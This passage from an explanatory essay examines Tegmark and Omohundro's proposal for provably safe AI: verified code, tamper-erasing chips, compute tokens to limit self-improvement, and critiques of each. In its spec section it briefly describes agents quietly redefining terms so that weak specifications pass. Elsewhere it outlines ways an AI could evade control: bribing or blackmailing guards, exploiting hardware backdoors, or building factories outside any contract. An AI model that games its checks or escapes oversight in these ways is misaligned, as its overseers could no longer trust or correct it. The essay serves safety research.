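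EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proof covers a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not the whole library. The app itself has not been verified. An attacker who took over the phone's operating system could read messages on the screen without violating any of the proved properties.

### Programs that nobody can verify

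Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Rice's theorem extends this to every non-trivial question about what programs compute. So no method can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones. For example, a program might search for a counterexample to an unproved conjecture and erase the disk if it finds one. Proving this program harmless would require proving the conjecture.

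But a programmer who wants a safe program has no reason to write that one. The gatekeeper in the computing-budget example needed only a few lines of proof because its rule was written with the limit in mind. Proof-carrying code relies on this freedom to choose a design that can be proved safe. The recipient refuses any program without a proof, including some that are safe. Turing's result guarantees that such programs exist, but is no reason to think people will need them.

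A related argument concerns a verifier that people trust completely. Suppose a system V says of programs that they stop or that they run forever. It may decline to answer, but it never makes a false claim. Now build a program D that runs V on D itself and follows this rule:

- if V answers "D runs forever", D stops;
- if V answers anything else, or never answers, D runs forever.

V can't output "D runs forever", because D would then stop and the output would be false. So D does run forever, but V can never output that answer. A person who assumes V is never wrong can follow this reasoning and reach the right answer. Therefore, no system can be perfectly accurate, have people's complete trust in its accuracy, and match human reasoning on every question.

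The argument needs all of those conditions, and "every question" has to include questions built from the system's own code. It doesn't apply to a system that is occasionally wrong, or to one that people trust only on a limited range of questions. V could copy the person's reasoning if it could assume its own accuracy, but Löb's theorem makes that difficult, just as it makes trusting a successor difficult. This does little to weaken Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, because the plan doesn't require a verifier to match people on every question and the recipient can refuse to run D.

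### Can verified code compete?

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained Hypothesis, a software-testing library with about a million users, has more practical doubts. He likes formal verification, but in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated* he argues that its supporters overstate what it can do. Even a small AI model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for verification tools to handle usefully. Treating the model's rounded arithmetic as exact would simplify the problem, but he thinks the conclusions would then be irrelevant to the real model.

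Omohundro replies to this kind of objection that the AI must produce a separate program or a simple controller, with a proof that it meets the safety requirements, so nobody needs to verify the large network. If the AI can't do this, he thinks it should not act in a dangerous setting.

That reply makes the plan depend on how good the separate program is. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will outperform machine learning at the things machine learning does best. Developers who restricted themselves to verified code would then lose business to those who didn't, and the unverified systems would still need some other safeguard. Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that nothing is lost in the conversion also has a gap. A computer already runs the network as a program, but that program consists of the same billions of numbers. They need an equivalent program that is orderly enough to prove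 things about, and the fact that networks are good at learning doesn't show that one exists.

To illustrate his view, Tegmark imagines that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has worked out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. Rather than put him on board to steer, people would ask him to write the program and then verify it. The example suits the method because engineers can define a successful docking precisely, while nobody has a comparable definition of a good translation or a helpful conversation. Every task in the vericoding benchmark comes with a specification, so the high scores are evidence about problems that people already know how to specify.

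Developers could keep the neural network and accept a weaker guarantee. A verified gatekeeper might limit a translation model's memory and internet access with little loss of performance, but there would be no proof that the translations are accurate. The proof would protect people only from harms that the gatekeeper can detect, so a fluent but misleading translation would get through.

Hatfield-Dodds also doubts Tegmark's hope that AI will remain a tool. A user can turn a tool into an agent by asking it which action would be best, having it write the answer as commands for a robot, and repeating the request in a loop. A proof about the tool's code wouldn't prevent this unless the specification also restricted what people could connect the tool to.

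### A correct proof of the wrong thing

If the specification for adding binary numbers left out the requirement about the sum, a program that always returned an empty list would pass, because an empty list contains no digits other than 0 and 1. Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of successful solutions and found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak in this way. A further 15% had specifications poorly translated from another language.

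An agent can also change what a specification means without altering its wording. Lwin gives the example of a theorem about the greatest element of a set. If the agent redefines "greatest element" to mean "element", the theorem reads as before but becomes much easier to prove. His framework therefore checks for new definitions as well as changes to the text.

Other specifications are sound but incomplete. The proof by Sun and colleagues shows that the cryptographic functions return the right results, but not that they take the same time whatever the secret key is. Attackers can sometimes work out a key from small differences in timing.

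Developers can test a specification by trying it on programs they know to be faulty. Schneier (2026), in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*, quotes a report that DeepMind's system found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal it examined. When the researchers ran it on older versions with known flaws, it identified the flaws and showed that those versions could not pass. This is good evidence that the specification excludes past mistakes. Signal's verifiers could also draw on decades of work by cryptographers on what "secure" should mean, including many definitions that turned out to be wrong. People who want to specify that an AI must not harm humanity have no such record and can't safely build one by trial and error.

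## Can proof secure the physical world, and is it the only path?

Verified software gives little protection if the same computer also runs unverified software. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore want to build the rules into provably compliant hardware, meaning physical devices that provably meet a specification. Their examples include a lock that opens only for the correct key, a plane that cannot be flown into buildings, and a chip that runs only programs that come with a valid proof.

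A provable contract is secure hardware that controls such a device, permitting an action only after checking that it complies with a formal rule. The check might involve a digital signature, a zero-knowledge proof or the proof attached to a program. Provable contracts generalise the "smart contracts" used on blockchains, which are programs that make a payment once certain conditions hold. People keep ordinary contracts mostly because a court can punish them if they don't, but an AI may not care about courts. A provable meta-contract governs how people create or change other contracts, for instance by fixing a voting procedure. At the highest level, Tegmark and Omohundro imagine a meta-contract that encodes basic human values, which is the hardest form of the specification problem.

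They would begin by securing nuclear weapons and biological laboratories, then the chips that run advanced AI and the factories that make them. They worry about relying on human guards because an AI could persuade, bribe or blackmail a small group of people. People can also be careless with security procedures. They note that for 15 years the code that prevented an unauthorised launch of US nuclear missiles was eight zeros.

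### Keys that erase themselves

A rule built into a chip is useless if somebody can open the chip and change it. In Tegmark and Omohundro's design, each device holds a secret cryptographic key and has sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration, radiation, and electric and magnetic fields. A contract specifies which readings count as an attack, when to warn other devices, and when to erase the key. Erasing the key, which engineers call zeroisation, leaves an intruder unable to sign anything with the hardware. A laboratory could have a physical equivalent that destroys dangerous samples.

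Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that an intruder who only wants to cause disruption could set off the erasure deliberately. Devices could also erase themselves by accident. If each did so once in, say, a thousand years, a network of a million devices would lose about three a day. Less sensitive triggers would reduce these losses but make it easier for attackers to tamper with a device without setting off the erasure.

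Tegmark and Omohundro want a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, and they list this among their open problems. In one attack they cite, someone hides an extra capacitor in a chip during manufacture. The capacitor charges a little each time the chip runs a certain rare instruction, and once full, it opens a back door. Sensors designed to detect a break-in would miss a flaw that was there from the start.

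### Limiting self-improvement through chips

Tegmark and Omohundro suggest several ways to control AI through the chips it runs on:

- programs that expire on a set date, which the chip checks against a secure clock;
- chips that work only in permitted places, according to a secure GPS module;
- chips that need a steady supply of cryptographic tokens to keep running.

Tegmark and Omohundro credit the token idea to Anthony Aguirre. A regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would distribute them among its machines. If the tokens expired quickly, the regulator could shut everything down by issuing no more. They compare this to dangerous bacteria that scientists breed to need a rare chemical, so that the bacteria die if they escape the laboratory.

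The tokens would slow self-improvement. If a project receives tokens for 1,000 chip-hours a day and training a successor takes 100,000 chip-hours, the project needs at least 100 days, and the regulator can stop it on any of them. But if the system discovers a training method that needs a tenth of the computing, the successor could be ready in 10 days. The tokens counter the drive to acquire resources much better than the drive to use them efficiently.

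The requirement for proofs would constrain the successor's design more directly, since a chip that runs only compliant programs would reject any new version without a valid proof. But this makes training awkward, because developers have to run a new neural network many times before anyone knows what it has learned, so they can't prove much about its behaviour in advance. Either the chips can't train new networks, or the proof must be about a secure enclosure around the network. The enclosure looks more practical, but it would have to hold a system whose abilities nobody has yet measured.

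Omohundro has also acknowledged that small models running on phones may become capable enough to cause harm. Rationing the chips in large data centres would do little to control those models.

### A bioterrorist attack

Tegmark and Omohundro apply their approach to a scenario in which terrorists use AI to design a lethal virus, hire a laboratory to make it, and spread it over a city with drones. Other AI systems publicise the attack on social media. They propose a checkpoint at every stage, and someone would have to write a different specification for each one.

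| Stage | Proposed checkpoint | What people must specify |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the virus | The design system produces only designs proved safe for humans | What harms a human body |
| Running the AI | Data-centre chips run only certified programs | What a certified program may do |
| Obtaining other chips | Factories sell only chips with safety checks | Which checks a chip needs |
| Making the DNA | The synthesis machine requires a proof of safety | Which sequences are allowed |
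| Spreading the virus | Drones fly only with a proof of safety | Where a drone may fly, and with what load |
| Publicising the attack | Accounts need proof that a human runs them | What counts as human control |

A single effective checkpoint might stop the terrorists, because they have to get past every checkpoint on their route. But each checkpoint has to cover all the available machines. A perfect lock on new DNA synthesisers would not help if the terrorists could buy an old, unlocked one.

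Proving DNA safe for humans is far beyond present science. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't yet know what much of the genetic material in the human body does. Critics have made the same point about simulating the human body. In 2022, a leading project simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells and a virus may take years to do its damage. Scientists also lack the measurements they would need to start simulating a whole body.

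Omohundro replies that he meant people, not a machine, to work out which sequences are harmful. A biosafety board would list and sign the permitted sequences, and the synthesiser would make nothing without a valid signature. The theorem would then cover only signatures and hardware, not biology. This project is much more plausible, and it doesn't need the stronger claim attacked by critics who demand a simulated human body. But the 2023 paper can be read as making that stronger claim, because it asks for designs that are "provably safe for humans".

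The narrower version leaves the biological judgement to the board. A list of forbidden pathogens would miss a new virus, like the one the terrorists in the scenario have designed. A list of permitted sequences would stop it but would also block much research. There are about 10^60 possible DNA sequences of just 100 letters, so the board could approve only a tiny fraction of them. It would also have to consider whether someone could combine harmless sequences into a harmful one. In the discussion under *Provably Safe AI*, Hatfield-Dodds proposes the exercise of writing a specification for a biology laboratory that blocks unsafe outcomes without blocking the work of Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher.

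### The argument from completeness

The title of the 2023 paper calls provable safety "the only path to controllable AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence. The text is more cautious and says that it is likely the only way to avoid existential risk. Tegmark and Omohundro base the claim on Gödel's completeness theorem, which is different from his better-known incompleteness theorems. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

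1. If a statement is true in every structure that satisfies a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms.
2. So if a safety property has no proof, it fails in at least one such structure.
3. Computers have a finite number of states, so the failure is something the machine could really do.
4. A sufficiently powerful AI may find the failure, and a malicious one will exploit it.

The third step needs finiteness because axioms can describe more than their author intended. For example, the usual axioms of arithmetic also fit structures that contain extra "numbers". A statement can be true of the ordinary numbers and still have no proof, because it is false in one of these other structures. With a finite machine, the axioms can list every state and every possible step between them. Only one structure then fits the axioms, so a property can't hold for the machine but fail in some other structure.

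For such a machine, the conclusion doesn't require Gödel's theorem. One can list every state the machine could reach from its initial state. The list is a proof if every state on it is safe, and otherwise the route to an unsafe state is a violation. The eight-bit gatekeeper in the computing-budget example has 256 possible totals. If requests are also eight bits long, there are 65,536 combinations of total and request, which a laptop can check in a moment. The check would find the combination of 90 and 200, where the gatekeeper grants far more than remains.

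In a fully specified finite system, a safety property of this kind has either a proof or a violation, but the proof may be far too long to find. A memory of only 300 bits, less than 40 bytes, has about 2 × 10^90 states. A computer that checked 10^18 of them every second would need about 2 × 10^72 seconds to check them all, and the universe is roughly 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Many systems have much shorter proofs, like the few lines of induction for the gatekeeper, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a short proof exists.

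Omohundro responds that competent programmers already have an argument in their heads for why their code is correct. Formal versions of informal proofs are usually four to ten times as long, so if the argument is sound, an AI should be able to write it out formally. This is a good answer for systems that people design with verification in mind, but a weaker one for human cells and societies, which nobody designed.

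The fourth step has a similar weakness, because an attacker may be unable to find a violation that certainly exists. For example, an intruder could guess a door's secret 256-bit key on the first try, so the claim "no intruder ever gets in" is false and has no proof. People rely on such doors anyway, because the chance of a correct guess is about 1 in 10^77. Tegmark and Omohundro's own contracts depend on keys and signatures of this kind.

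Cryptographers prove something weaker, usually that a break is very unlikely if some mathematical problem is hard. Omohundro explains that they add an axiom that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they do. Public-key systems rest on what he calls "much dicier assumptions", such as the assumption that factoring large numbers is hard, which would fail against a large quantum computer. A proof that failure is improbable under stated assumptions can still be extremely valuable, but it doesn't show that failure is impossible. The argument from completeness gives no reason to think that only proofs of impossibility can justify confidence.

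Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that an adversary can manipulate evidence but cannot prove a falsehood. Omohundro adds that passing tests gives little assurance against an attacker who searches for an unusual input that nobody tested. This is a strong argument against relying on tests alone, but people still need evidence that the chip matches its model.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anybody builds it soon, also reject proof as the standard. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they write that proving that a superintelligence will be good is probably impossible even in principle, and that such a standard probably wouldn't be worth requiring because society can reasonably take justified risks. They still don't think current methods are good enough, and they think the danger is so large that developers should stop, whether or not anyone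 can prove anything.

### Bounds in place of simulation

Critics of the programme stress that proofs are about symbols rather than the physical world. Engineers verified the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. By one analysis, software faults made up only about a fifth of the risk of failure on Mars missions, so removing them would leave most of the risk.

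Omohundro answers that physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter. The standard theories hold up to energies of about 10^11 electronvolts, while chemical bonds involve fewer than 10. Designers also don't need to simulate a system in order to prove something about it. He gives the example of a weight on an ideal spring, which obeys

m × (acceleration) = −k × x,

where m is the mass, x is the distance from the resting position and k is the stiffness. It follows that the total energy E, which is ½mv² + ½kx² for a weight moving at speed v, never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, so x can never exceed √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre and an energy of 1 joule, the weight stays within 1 metre of its resting position for ever. Nobody has to calculate its path.

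The result depends on nothing adding energy. If a motor might push the weight, the designers need a limit on the motor too. Useful bounds are also harder to find for complicated systems. The discussion under *Provably Safe AI* includes a simple case, in which x is between 0 and 1 and a program computes x − x, which is always 0. A method that bounds each term separately doesn't use the fact that the terms are equal, so it reports a range from −1 to 1. Over billions of operations in a neural network, such errors can grow until the range is too wide to be useful. Better methods keep track of how the quantities are related, but they require more computation.

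Knowing the fundamental laws of physics doesn't tell an engineer which simplifications are safe. Engineers draw circuit diagrams as if the power source never fails, but in 2024 a ship lost power and destroyed the Francis Scott Key Bridge in Baltimore. Omohundro suggests encoding engineers' design rules in a proof language, so that anyone can check that a bridge follows them. This would catch mistakes and corner-cutting. But the rules work partly because the people who use them want the bridge to stand, and a designer who wanted it to fall could look for a weakness that the rules don't cover. Omohundro recognises a version of this problem. He notes that if an adversary tampers with the manufacture of steel beams, the engineers' assumptions about steel no longer hold, so the formal model has to include the ways its own assumptions could fail.

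He also accepts that some assumptions of physics have no formal derivation. One is "molecular chaos", the assumption that the velocities of colliding gas particles are unrelated. He would add such assumptions as axioms, and he concedes that this is risky if a powerful AI could arrange matter to violate them. For physical failures, he promises only a bound on their probability and designs that limit the damage. This is a more modest claim than the 2023 paper's comparison of compliant hardware to the laws of physics.

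### Is this the machine in the proof?

Suppose a manufacturer proves that a synthesiser design makes only signed sequences. A buyer still has to know that the machine on the bench follows the design, with no extra wires or defective parts. Taking it apart would be slow and might create new security risks. Someone who uses an AI system over the internet can't inspect the hardware. A signature from the remote chip shows that somebody has the chip's key, but not that the rest of the machine is as described.

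Tegmark and Omohundro propose protecting the whole supply chain. Provably secure factories would make the devices, records would track each part, and designers would make hardware easier to inspect. The proposal faces a problem like that of Thompson's corrupted compiler, because a factory's machines come from other factories. At some point people have to trust equipment because they have examined it, and the proofs can build on that. This is no reason to abandon the approach, but it means the guarantee depends partly on continuing inspection.

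*Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) adds that a system with one very solid component still depends on several imperfect layers for its security. Omohundro agrees that people will have to combine proved components in unproved ways for some time, but he regards every unproved part as a potential vulnerability.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The 2024 paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a broader and more qualified claim. Its approach has three parts:

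- a world model, which describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The world model can include probabilities, so a proof might show that the chance of harm stays below a stated limit. For DNA synthesis, the paper suggests keeping the risk of harmful uses below a conservative bound. It also says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to such guarantees, and mentions extracting understandable policies from neural networks as an alternative. This withdraws the 2023 title's claim that provable safety is the "only path", though Tegmark and Omohundro co-wrote both papers.

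Hatfield-Dodds turned down an invitation to be a co-author, and thinks the paper is too dismissive of other methods. In his talk he objects that a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that it matches reality closely enough. He would rather researchers worked directly on what could go wrong. His objection about the guarantee is sound, but an explicit world model is still useful in practice because it gives critics specific assumptions to challenge, as seL4's list of assumptions does for its kernel.

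### A bet on a lock

Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 proposals include designing a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick, a project small enough to test whether proof can secure physical objects. Omohundro would separate the part that reads the key from the part that checks it, because ordinary locks do both at once and lockpickers exploit this. Even for a lock, the specification is tricky. One commenter asked whether a key-shaped device with electronically adjustable cuts would count as a pick.

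Hatfield-Dodds called the lock a "beautifully compact crux" and offered to bet that nobody would succeed. Omohundro declined, saying that he didn't bet, and Goldhaber accepted. Goldhaber staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000, on these terms:

- Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless there is a formally verified design, a proof that it can't be mechanically picked, and at least three working copies.
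- If the lock exists, Goldhaber wins at the end of 2027 provided that experts have made credible attempts to pick it and failed. One success is enough for Hatfield-Dodds to win.
- The design must allow at least a thousand different secure keys, and the experts may study it beforehand.
- If production is in doubt or nobody makes a credible attempt, each gives half his stake to charity.

At these odds Goldhaber needed about a 9% chance of winning to break even. He later wrote that his estimate had fallen below 10%, because he had expected at least one relevant project to start within six months and none had. He did not concede, since he was unsure how much AI might speed up the work. The discussion recorded no winner as of July 2026, and the first deadline is the end of December.

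If the deadline passes without a lock, that will be better evidence of how little effort researchers made than of whether a provably secure lock is possible, because nobody will have tried and failed to prove one secure. A missed deadline would still count against the hope that researchers would quickly take up the physical half of the programme, since the lock was one of its simplest projects.

### Getting from here to there

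The plan needs almost everyone to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro call for global standards that require every supplier of sufficiently powerful hardware to build in the checks. They compare this to the approval of new drugs, except that the chips would enforce the rules automatically. They ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion, when the world's annual output is about $105 trillion, but they don't estimate the plan's cost.

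Chips already in use have no such checks, and many have flaws that are hard to repair. Omohundro points to Sinkclose, a vulnerability in AMD processors going back to 2006. One commenter on *Provably Safe AI* estimated that the proposed projects would take at least five to ten years and an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, even with help from powerful AI. Omohundro replied that AI would do most of the work. The commenter accepted this but thought that changing people's habits and replacing physical equipment would cause the real delay. Omohundro called the human response "the great unknown" and suspected that the big changes would come only after AI had caused disasters. He has said that the transition may involve great hardship and loss of life.

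Goldhaber and Omohundro argue against relying on a pause in AI development, because China or another country could gain an advantage by continuing. The same reasoning applies to their own plan, since a country that would ignore a pause could also make chips that need no tokens. They hope secure hardware would let governments verify each other's compliance with a treaty, which might make an agreement more stable than a bare promise. But the governments would first need to agree to install the hardware, and a pause might give them time to do it. Omohundro says he would welcome a pause if one were possible, and would use it to develop provable safety.

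An AI could also work outside the system. In an exchange with Omohundro, one critic imagined an AI that builds its own factories underground or in space, where no contract controls the machines. Omohundro agreed that the problem was "potentially huge". His designs for a peaceful final state require every AI to operate within a single proved infrastructure, and he considers the period before that state is reached the most dangerous. He again suggested surveillance that provably protects privacy, now as a way for countries to monitor one another under a treaty. He added that he did not yet understand the dynamics very well.
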